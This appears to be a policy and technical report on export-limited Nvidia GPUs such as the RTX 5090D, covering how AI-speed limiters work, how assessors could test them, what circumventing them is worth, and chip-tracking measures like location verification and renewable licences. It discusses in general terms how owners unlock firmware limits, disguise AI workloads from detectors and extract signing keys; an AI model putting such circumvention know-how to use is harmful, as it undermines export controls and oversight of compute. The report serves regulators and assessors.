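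A cap on the tensor cores also slows legitimate uses, such as DLSS, photo editing and a student's experiments with a small model. Games slow down less than the size of the cap suggests, since tensor work takes up only part of each frame. But a very tight cap would spoil DLSS, which helps to sell the card. Detecting AI workloads would allow a much stricter limit, as detection did with mining, because the limit would not apply to games. A regulator who wanted an export variant to be nearly useless for AI would therefore need either reliable detection or buyers who can do without DLSS.

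A cap is also easier to defend under the export rule, because it lowers the top speed any program can reach on the card as sold.

### Which kind the RTX 5090D seems to have

The evidence that the RTX 5090D detects AI work consists of Omonob's post on the Chiphell forum. The three-second delay described in the post is technically plausible, since Kimpson's monitor typically took about that long to detect hidden training. But hardware enthusiasts had known since 2021 that the mining limiter also took a few seconds to act, so the detail could easily be an assumption carried over from the older cards. Omonob also reportedly wrote that generative AI was exempt. To exempt it, the limiter would have to distinguish training a model from running one, which even detectors built for the purpose do unreliably once users adapt.

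Nvidia's rating of 2,375 AI TOPS fits a cap better than a detector, because a card that ran at full speed until a detector reacted would exceed that rating. A modest cap would also let Nvidia keep advertising DLSS 4 without the risk that the driver mistakes a game for AI.

The driver could combine the two designs by capping tensor operations except when a program is drawing graphics. This would leave games unaffected without analysing their behaviour. Nothing published rules this out, and it would explain why some owners believed the card reacts to AI. It would also be a crude form of detection, since some AI programs run through graphics interfaces.

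An unconditional cap on the tensor cores is the more likely design, though much of the debate rests only on Nvidia's silence and one anonymous post. If the card has such a cap, the research on disguising AI work has little bearing on it, because an owner could recover the missing speed only by changing the firmware or driver that imposes the cap.

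## How to test a limited chip, and what the limit costs its user

Nvidia's specifications don't show whether the RTX 5090D has a cap or a workload detector. An assessor with one of these cards and an ordinary RTX 5090 could probably find out in a day. No test program reaches a chip's full theoretical speed, so a result from a limited chip means little until the assessor has run the same program on an unrestricted one in the same computer.

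### Peak speed in every number format

The assessor starts by measuring the tensor cores at each bit length, because the US rule counts a chip's highest score and a limiter may not cover every format. The table shows the RTX 5090's peak speed and the speed an RTX 5090D should reach under each of the two designs that fit Nvidia's rating, in trillions of operations a second.

| Calculation | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090D with a fixed ceiling | RTX 5090D with all tensor work slowed by 29 per cent |
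|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 419 | 297 | 297 |
| 16-bit products, 32-bit totals | 209.5 | 209.5 | 148 |
| 8-bit | 838 | 594 | 594 |
| 4-bit | 1,676 | 1,188 | 1,188 |

The second row would show which design Nvidia chose. The other rows would show whether the limit exists, but only if the RTX 5090D is compared with the ordinary RTX 5090. If the test program reaches 70 per cent of a chip's peak, an unrestricted RTX 5090 would have a measured TPP of 4,693 and appear to be under the 4,800 threshold. The RTX 5090D has a limit if it scores 71 per cent of the RTX 5090's result, and no limit if the two results match.

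Some test programs understate a chip far more than that. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* examined the CMP 170HX, a mining card with the A100's architecture but reduced general computing speed. The researcher measured more than 15 times the 32-bit speed after building the same test programs in a non-standard way.

Four-bit speed is hard to test with everyday programs. Puget Systems, a workstation builder, found in early 2025 that almost no software used the four-bit format. An assessor may have to write a test or ask the chipmaker for one.

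A measurement above the declared figure proves the declaration wrong, but one below it proves much less, because another program might run faster.

### Longer runs and other programs

According to a forum post reported by Tom's Hardware, the RTX 5090D locks itself after three seconds. A two-second test would miss such a limiter. An hour-long test that records only the average speed would miss the fast start, because three seconds at full speed raise the average by about 0.03 per cent. The assessor should record the speed several times a second, because TPP is a maximum and the fast start therefore matters legally.

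A limiter could also wait much longer than three seconds before taking effect. Free stress-testing programs can load a card for hours, with or without its tensor cores, so testing for a longer delay costs little more than electricity. But cards also slow down when they get hot or reach their power limit. When owners unlocked RTX 3090s in October 2026, Tom's Hardware reported gains of 25 to 67 per cent in one 16-bit format, with the smallest gain on cards held to 225 watts. Both test cards therefore need the same power limit and similar cooling.

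The assessor should repeat the run with a training program, a chatbot, an image generator and a non-AI matrix multiplication. If the RTX 5090D stops at the same ceiling in all four, the limit is an unconditional cap. If the ceiling changes with the program, software is probably classifying the work.

Each program must also use the tensor cores heavily enough that they limit its speed. When Puget Systems generated images one at a time, the RTX 5080 beat the faster RTX 5090, probably because the CPU was limiting both cards. The results looked normal only when it generated four or more images at once. In the one-image test, a limited card would have seemed as fast as an unlimited one.

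Passing the test shows only that the limit worked for the programs and running times the assessor tried. The detector might miss an unusual training program that the test left out.

### Older drivers, newer drivers and other operating systems

Puget Systems also found that its unrestricted RTX 5090 processed prompts on Windows only about as fast as an RTX 4080 Super, which has half the rated 8-bit speed. Tests on Linux did not show the slowdown, so the company suspected a driver fault. If the card had been an RTX 5090D, the testers could easily have mistaken the slowdown for the export limit.

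A driver can also change a card's top speed. Early in 2026 a new driver cut one RTX 5090's highest overclock from 3,165 megahertz to just under 3,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia driver 595.71 reportedly limits overclocks on some GeForce GPUs*. Owners of several other RTX 5090s saw no change. In August a later driver stopped a program that owners used to raise the power limits of RTX 50 cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest driver update breaks mVolt+ overclocking functionality*. With that program, one RTX 5090 had drawn 650 to 700 watts in games, up from about 450. An assessor who tested only the newest driver would have missed what owners could do with an older one.

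The assessor should therefore repeat the speed tests on several cards, with every official driver that recognises the model, on both Windows and Linux. A pass would show that Nvidia has not repeated its 2021 mistake of releasing a driver without the limit. The tests would not cover future releases or drivers that owners have modified.

### Several cards

The next test runs the same training program on one, two, four and eight cards. Nvidia also restricts direct transfers between ordinary RTX 5090s, so the assessor needs a set of those for comparison. If eight cards train about five times as fast as one for both models, the Chinese model has no extra lock. If the Chinese cards can't work together, or train no faster together than one does alone, the forum post was right.

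This result applies only to the driver tested, because an owner can modify the driver, as the Tsinghua researchers did to speed up transfers between ordinary RTX 5090s.

### Firmware, and a team paid to break the limit

To test the firmware, the assessor installs each official version that the card accepts and measures the card's speed again after each one. The assessor also checks that the card refuses official firmware for the unrestricted model. A card that passes handles these versions correctly, but its firmware may still have an undiscovered flaw.

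Nvidia's cap on 16-bit calculations with 32-bit totals, for example, would probably have passed this test on an RTX 30 card for years, until modders got around it using a flaw in firmware that Nvidia had signed. According to Tom's Hardware, one version of the RTX 3080 Ti stayed at half speed while the modders unlocked closely related cards, so an assessor can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

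The most expensive test is to hire specialists, give them a fixed budget and see how much speed they recover. They should be free to remove the limit or to rewrite an AI program so that it loses less speed, as DeepSeek did with the H800. A useful result would state the effort and the gain, such as "four engineers, three months, a gain of 5 per cent". Only the regulator and the chipmaker should receive the details.

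If the team fails to break the limit, the regulator learns that breaking it probably costs more than the team's budget. A better team, or one with stolen documents, might still do it for less. The budget should therefore be close to what a large buyer would save by breaking the limit.

### The laboratory test that US rules require

US export rules require laboratory testing in one case, when a company wants case-by-case review of a licence to sell H200-class chips to China or Macau. Under the January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and test the chips there. It may not have a stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the export beyond its fee.

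Before each shipment, the laboratory must confirm that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory packaged with the processor are "at or below" the figures in the licence application. The exporter then sends the laboratory's certificate to the bureau, which can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason.

It is difficult to verify that a chip performs "at or below" a limit, because a speed test shows only the minimum a chip can do. The rule doesn't specify test programs, drivers or running times. These problems hardly matter for the H200, which Nvidia has not weakened, because the laboratory mainly has to confirm that the boxes contain H200s and nothing faster.

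The laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses from each batch, and the rule doesn't set the sample's size. Suppose 1 chip in 100 were a faster model. The chance of finding at least one is:

Chance of detection = 1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of chips tested at random

The chance is 26 per cent with 30 chips and 95 per cent with 300. Testing a software limiter takes a much smaller sample, because every card of a model normally ships with the same code.

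The rule requires no test after export, and it does not require the laboratory to check whether an owner could later raise the four figures. The conditions that apply in China cover who may use the chips, including remotely, and the physical security of the site. The bureau may check the exporter's certifications by any method it chooses, but the performance certifications describe the chips before export.

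The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that testing would verify a product's "performance and security", but the rule itself mentions only "technical capabilities and functions". A laboratory could therefore certify a chip without trying to alter its firmware. However, if an applicant declared that customers could not remove a limiter, the laboratory would arguably have to check that claim, because it must confirm what the application states about the chip's functions.

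The testing requirement also adds to the price. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the US first. Financial Express reported a 25 per cent tariff on H200s that do so. The RTX 5090D, which reportedly relies on software for its limit, avoids the tariff and falls outside the only testing requirement, because a gaming card with a TPP below 4,800 needs no licence under 3A090.

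### What a 29 per cent cut costs in extra cards

By Nvidia's own ratings, the RTX 5090D keeps 71 per cent of the RTX 5090's AI speed. If the work divides easily among cards, the buyer can make up the difference with more of them:

Cards needed for each unrestricted card = 1 ÷ 0.71 = 1.41

A buyer who wanted the computing power of 1,000 RTX 5090s would need about 1,410 RTX 5090Ds. At the launch price of about $2,250, the 410 extra cards cost roughly $920,000. At 575 watts each, they also draw up to 236 kilowatts, which would cost about $200,000 a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

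This sum is the most a buyer would pay to defeat the limiter. Unlocking 1,000 cards adds as much speed as buying 410 more, so unlocking each card is worth about $920, ignoring electricity. An unlock that cost $1 million to engineer would pay for itself at about 1,100 cards. It would be worth over $9 million to a buyer with 10,000 cards, so a regulator who spent $200,000 on a team to attack the limit would be spending far too little.

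The price of the limited card matters as much as its speed. At launch the RTX 5090D cost roughly the RTX 5090's American list price of $2,000 plus Chinese sales tax, so buyers got no discount for the lost performance. Nvidia's data-centre chips may be different. The B30A, a weaker chip planned for China, reportedly has half the computing power of Nvidia's B300. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 per cent more than a B300 cluster with the same peak performance and memory bandwidth. A lower price per chip would offset most of the cut in computing power.

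The limited gaming card also remains cheap compared with data-centre chips. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that high-end gaming cards offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-centre chips. A 29 per cent cut would reduce that advantage to between 2.1 and 4.3 times. The paper also estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025. The limit could raise that to about four times. Neither comparison suggests that the cut would change many buyers' decisions.

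### When memory sets the speed

The 41 per cent applies only while the tensor cores are the bottleneck. For a program that uses them part of the time, the extra cards shrink in proportion:

Extra cards = share of time that depends on the tensor cores × 41 per cent

A chatbot that spends a fifth of its time reading prompts and the rest writing answers would need about 8 per cent more cards. The October 2026 unlock had a similarly uneven effect on RTX 30 cards, which processed prompts 14 to 36 per cent faster but wrote answers at almost the same speed.

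Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, studied the two stages separately in a simulated A100. They wanted to find ways to slow a dangerous AI system while it runs, but the results also apply to export limits. Cutting the chip's shared cache, a small store of fast memory next to the processors, to an eighth of its size slowed prompt reading by 71 to 80 per cent, depending on how they cut it, and barely affected writing. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed writing by 80 per cent and hardly changed reading. A regulator who wants to limit chatbots would therefore have to restrict memory as well as arithmetic.

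The table shows how many limited chips match 1,000 unrestricted ones, assuming the work divides perfectly and a single bottleneck sets the speed. In the H20 rows, the unrestricted chip is the H100.

| Chip and work | Speed left | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090D, tensor cores set the speed | 71% | 1,410 |
| RTX 5090D, chatbot that reads prompts a fifth of the time | 92% | 1,080 |
| RTX 5090D, writing text for one user | 100% | 1,000 |
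| RTX 5090D V2, writing text for one user | 75% | 1,330 |
| H20, arithmetic sets the speed | 15% | 6,690 |
| H20, writing text for one user | 119% | 840 |

### When the cards cannot work together

The sum also assumes that the added cards can share the work without losing speed. If slow links cut each one to 80 per cent of its speed, the buyer in the example would need about 510 extra cards instead of 410.

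A lock that actually stopped cards from communicating would affect some buyers much more than others. A company whose model fits on one card would lose nothing more. A laboratory training a model too large for one card could not make up the loss by adding more cards. Even a model small enough for one card would take too long to train. The Tsinghua run, which would last nearly two years on one RTX 5090, would last 2.6 years on a card 29 per cent slower.

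Breaking the lock would save such a laboratory the price of the next-best hardware. That saving could be large, since IAPS puts the price of a data-centre GPU at more than ten times that of a high-end gaming card. A stricter limit therefore gives buyers more reason to attack it, so the regulator should spend more on testing it.

### How long a test result stays valid

A test can certify the chip as shipped, with the firmware, drivers and programs that the assessor used. It cannot certify the same chip after its owner has had it for a year, unless the limit comes from disabled circuits that the owner cannot restore. The certificate should list the firmware, drivers and programs, along with the date.

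The RTX 4090D has both kinds of limit. A laboratory that counted the card's processor blocks at launch would get the same number today, but any measurement it made then of the cap on 16-bit calculations with 32-bit totals would be out of date since the experimental unlock of October 2026.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* points out that export controls rest on the assumption that somebody can verify compliance after the sale, but provide no way to do it. A regulator could buy used cards in China every year and rerun the tests with the drivers and firmware then in circulation. That would reveal any unlock that had become public, but not one a single company kept secret.

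## What could enforce a limit better than a driver

However well a driver limit is written, the chip's owner can replace the driver without anyone outside the building finding out. The main alternatives rely on a secret key that the factory stores inside the chip, where the owner cannot easily reach it. With that key, the chip can show an official which chip it is and what firmware it runs, or run slowly until somebody authorises it.

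### Proving where a chip is

Of the alternatives, location verification is the closest to being used. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, while the server times the exchange. The number has to be new each time, or an owner could store old replies and play them back from somewhere else. The signature shows which chip answered, and the time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light.

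Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, which is 100 kilometres there and back:

Greatest possible distance = reply time in milliseconds × 100 kilometres

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send chips to Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, gets a signed reply from one of them after 5 milliseconds. If the signal travelled through fibre, the chip is within 500 kilometres of Singapore. A reply over fibre from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious official would allow for 750 kilometres, which still excludes all of China.

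A slow reply shows much less. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Kuala Lumpur on an indirect connection. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but cannot locate one whose owner won't cooperate.

In 2024 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged timed replies the most promising way to verify a chip's location. Satellite positioning does badly by comparison because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through a data centre's walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the median accuracy of timed replies at about 60 miles (nearly 100 kilometres). The best case is about 20 miles, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security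 and Emerging Technology, as summarised in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either figure is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell apart two data centres in one city, so an operator could move chips across town from an approved customer to an unapproved one undetected.

The method is cheap. Transformer cites IAPS estimates of 100 to 500 landmark servers at $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, plus a firmware update costing less than $1 million. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking, estimates that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were diverted to China in 2024. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the servers would cost a small fraction of the diverted chips' value. A small team has demonstrated the technique on an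 H100, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks.

The obvious attack is to extract a chip's key and put it in a computer near the landmark server, so that the computer answers in place of a chip in China. Each extraction takes skilled work, so the attack is more practical for a government than for a smuggler with 10,000 chips.

Verifying location doesn't help enforce the limit on an export variant, though, because Chinese buyers may legally own an RTX 5090D, and knowing that a card is in Shanghai doesn't show how fast it runs. Attestation is more relevant, because an official could ask for proof that sold cards still run the limited firmware. That proof would not reveal an altered driver, and the check works only if owners lose something by refusing the request.

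### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced it in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. On 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not yet law because Congress had not voted on the final defence package, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

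The act does not necessarily require timed replies. A July 2025 version, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lets the Commerce Department accept any of several mechanisms:

- periodic audits at the customer's site
- certificates from an American company that it still controls the chips
- timed replies to a landmark server
- other methods that the Commerce Secretary approves

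The first version of the bill gave the department 180 days. The March 2026 text gives it a year and, in a passage quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, makes the fair point that the audits need only be "periodic", so an operator who knows the date could hide violations beforehand. Much of the act's effect will depend on which option the department picks, and paper inventories are one possibility.

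In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia staff had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) had reported eleven months earlier that Nvidia was privately demonstrating location software, which makes Foster's account easy to believe. The feasibility objection now looks weak for data-centre chips.

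The Chip Security Act would do little for export variants because it covers a chip's location, not its speed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A kill switch disables a chip on command, and geofencing makes it work differently outside set borders.) The quoted words only keep the act from requiring such mechanisms, so a chipmaker could still add one, although the group describes the clause as a ban. Since a limiter hinders a chip's capability, the Commerce Department could hardly use this act to demand a stronger one.

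The defence bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to stop sales of "Blackwell-caliber" chips to China for at least 18 months. The RTX 5090D belongs to the Blackwell generation, but Eastland does not give the definition that determines whether it counts as "Blackwell-caliber" under the act.

### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It was voluntary when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. Earlier in November 2026, Nvidia had reportedly begun to require it of companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner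 status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

The customer installs a small open-source program on each server. The program reads the GPUs' sensors and settings, changes nothing, and sends the readings to Nvidia. Nvidia explained when it made the tool generally available that the program also collects a signed statement of each GPU's firmware and configuration once a day, which Nvidia compares with the values it expects from a genuine, up-to-date chip. A firmware limit needs this kind of check, which would reveal within a day that an owner had installed altered firmware or stayed on an old version with a known vulnerability.

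The signed check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre chips. The H20 and H200, the two chips at the centre of the argument over sales to China, belong to the older Hopper generation, so they can report their readings through the tool but cannot produce a signed check of their firmware. The tool does not support gaming cards.

The operator also runs the program on its own servers and decides which of them to enrol. A smuggler will not install it. Nvidia can learn from this only if it keeps a list of the chips it has sold to each operator and treats any chip that doesn't report as missing. Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia had given no start date, no list of chip models and no account of what happens to an operator that declines. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* also found no stated penalty. Nvidia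 could effectively penalise an operator by refusing to sell it more chips, but it is unclear whether it would do this to a large customer.

The coverage is still small. By the campaigners' estimate, smugglers moved more advanced chips into China in 2024 alone than Fleet Intelligence covers worldwide.

### Limits that the chip enforces itself

In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security invited comments on technical solutions that might qualify chips for an exemption from the export controls, in particular ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of them to train powerful models. Such a solution would let exporters sell these chips abroad while limiting their use after the sale.

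Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much work for the US government, answered in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) with two designs. One is a licence that the chip must renew. It could work as follows:

1. The chip leaves the factory with a signed licence for a fixed amount of work, and a counter inside the chip records how much it has done.
2. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops.
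3. The owner asks the issuer, which might be the chipmaker or a government office, for another licence.
4. The issuer checks whatever it cares about, such as the chip's location or its firmware, and signs a licence that only that chip will accept.

Limiting a licence with a counter of the work done is safer than giving it an expiry date, because a chip without a trusted clock has to get the time from a computer that the owner controls. The owner can load the licence by hand, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

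The main advantage of licences over a driver limit is that an owner who refused an update could lose the use of the chip, because the issuer could require proof of the latest firmware before signing the next licence. Licensing would also remove most of a smuggled chip's value. If each licence covered 90 days of work and the chip would otherwise last five years, a smuggler's customer would get at most 5 per cent of its useful life.

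RAND's other design caps how many chips may work together. Each chip would exchange data at full speed within a fixed group and slowly with everything else. With groups of 256, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have been split into eight groups, making it far harder to train V3 across them. But the two sets of chips DeepSeek used to answer users would have fitted inside one group, so the cap would barely have affected that work. The cap would also be hard to apply to gaming cards, which exchange data through the computer's ordinary slots. It would have to slow data that games load from disk as well, because a card cannot easily distinguish that from data sent by another card.

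The security of these limits would depend on the firmware beneath them. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that AI chips already had much of the necessary technology but that makers would have to harden it against determined attackers. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a separate processor that checks the AI chip's work against a set of rules, inside an enclosure that detects physical tampering. Officials could change the rules later without replacing the hardware. The enclosure would protect against an attacker who opens the case, which signed firmware alone does not do, but the proposal requires designing and testing new hardware. No chip on sale is known to contain such a processor.

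In a short reply to the bureau, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) offered "a cautionary note" that the burden would go well beyond engineering, because foreign buyers would avoid American chips if they thought Washington could watch how they used them. It also thought it very unlikely that such mechanisms could track semiconductors, of which more than a trillion ship worldwide each year. That total isn't relevant, because it includes chips in products like washing machines and the controls cover only a tiny share of it.

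In the same comments, the association also asked the bureau to exempt chips sold over the counter, arguing that nobody can effectively control them. That argument counts heavily against putting a renewable licence on a gaming card. Millions of owners would have to renew a licence every few months to play games, and a fault at the issuer could slow all their cards at once. A data-centre chip has a known owner with technical staff, so renewing its licence would be only a chore.

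The table compares the mechanisms as they stood in early December 2026. The last column concerns only the card's speed.

| Mechanism | What it stops | Readiness | Main objection | Would it hold an RTX 5090D to its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed, signed replies | Undetected moves to another country | Demonstrated on an H100 | Foreign buyers may distrust tracked chips | No, because the card may legally be in China |
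| Fleet Intelligence | Missing chips and altered firmware, at operators that enrol | In use on over 100,000 GPUs | Extra work for customers, and no stated penalty | No, because it covers only data-centre chips |
| Licence the chip must renew | Long use of smuggled chips, and owners who refuse updates | Published designs | Resembles a kill switch | Yes in principle, at great inconvenience to gamers |
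| Cap on linked chips | Large training clusters | Published designs | Leaves running finished models almost untouched | No, because each card keeps its own speed |
| Separate rule-checking processor | Rule-breaking, including by physical tampering | Early design | Cost and new hardware | Yes, but probably at too high a price for a gaming card |

Foster wants to go beyond tracking. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* reports that he plans a bill for early 2027 that would allow chips to run only with a valid licence. He wants this because, as CSET found, timed replies reveal smuggling only after it has happened and leave the smuggled chip working.

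### The dispute over back doors

In the summer of 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20. According to Transformer, the Chip Security Act, introduced two months earlier, appears to have prompted the concern. Nvidia responded with a public statement titled "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued that hackers and hostile governments could also exploit any hidden means of control. It cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in access for the authorities, in which researchers found serious flaws. In December 2025, while announcing what became Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors.

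Supporters of location verification reply that Nvidia is rejecting something they haven't asked for. Timed replies need no kill switch, reveal only a rough location and leave the customer's data where it is. Petrie told Transformer that the method relies on a signing key Nvidia already puts in its chips. The supporters are right on this narrow point, and Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers suggests that it can accept a version of the idea.

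Their reply does not cover a licence that the chip must renew, because a chip that slows down when no licence arrives has something very like a kill switch, whoever holds it. Its defenders can say that nobody could use the switch remotely, because the chip only waits for a file that its owner loads. But the issuer could switch chips off by declining to renew their licences. A thief who stole the issuer's signing key could not, though he could ruin the control by handing out free licences. A bank in Brazil or a ministry in Indonesia would have to trust Washington not to withhold renewals during a trade dispute, however the chip was designed.

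Milder measures also raise fears of losing customers. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warned that even a tracking mandate would make American technology look government-controlled, and Transformer noted that this could push buyers towards Huawei. Even without a mandate, China's regulator told companies to pause their H20 purchases because of its suspicions.

The evidence elsewhere is thinner and more mixed. International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026) that it would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if doing so helped its customers get chips approved (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Buyers who already need US government permission may find it easier to obtain chips whose location can be verified.

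### Smuggled chips and rented computing

Even a perfect limit on the RTX 5090D would not affect unrestricted chips, which reach China through intermediaries. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia typically imports them legally, relabels them and ships them on. Consignments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. According to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, Bloomberg found Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data centre, and the manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed it had originally shipped them to a Malaysian customer. Location verification could catch cases like this one.

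A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad over the internet. Proof of location doesn't prevent this, because the chip is where its licence requires it to be, and CSET noted that the method cannot show who is using the chip.

A Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this gap, though it still controls chip exports rather than rentals. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or about twenty other countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP scores, and 12 million is about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Separately, advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,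 Thailand or Brazil now need a licence unless they are going to American companies that meet reporting requirements.

A threshold of 750 chips still allows large training runs. DeepSeek's training run for V3, which took about two months, would take about five on 750 H100s at the same efficiency. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so a company might also stay below it by renting from several unconnected operators. That would not help with a single large training run, but it would suit a company that wanted to serve finished models to many users. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows its users, and an operator may find it hard to tell from outside whether a customer's chips are running one.

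Enforcement depends more on paperwork than on the chip. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. A tenant with a well-hidden parent company could pass, as a smuggler's shell company does. The reseller with the Malaysian hub told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance".

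The rule's legal basis may also need strengthening, and Nvidia supports legislation to give the rule explicit statutory authority. The House passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. The AI Overwatch Act also covers remote access, so the defence bill may permanently settle whether the bureau can regulate rented computing.
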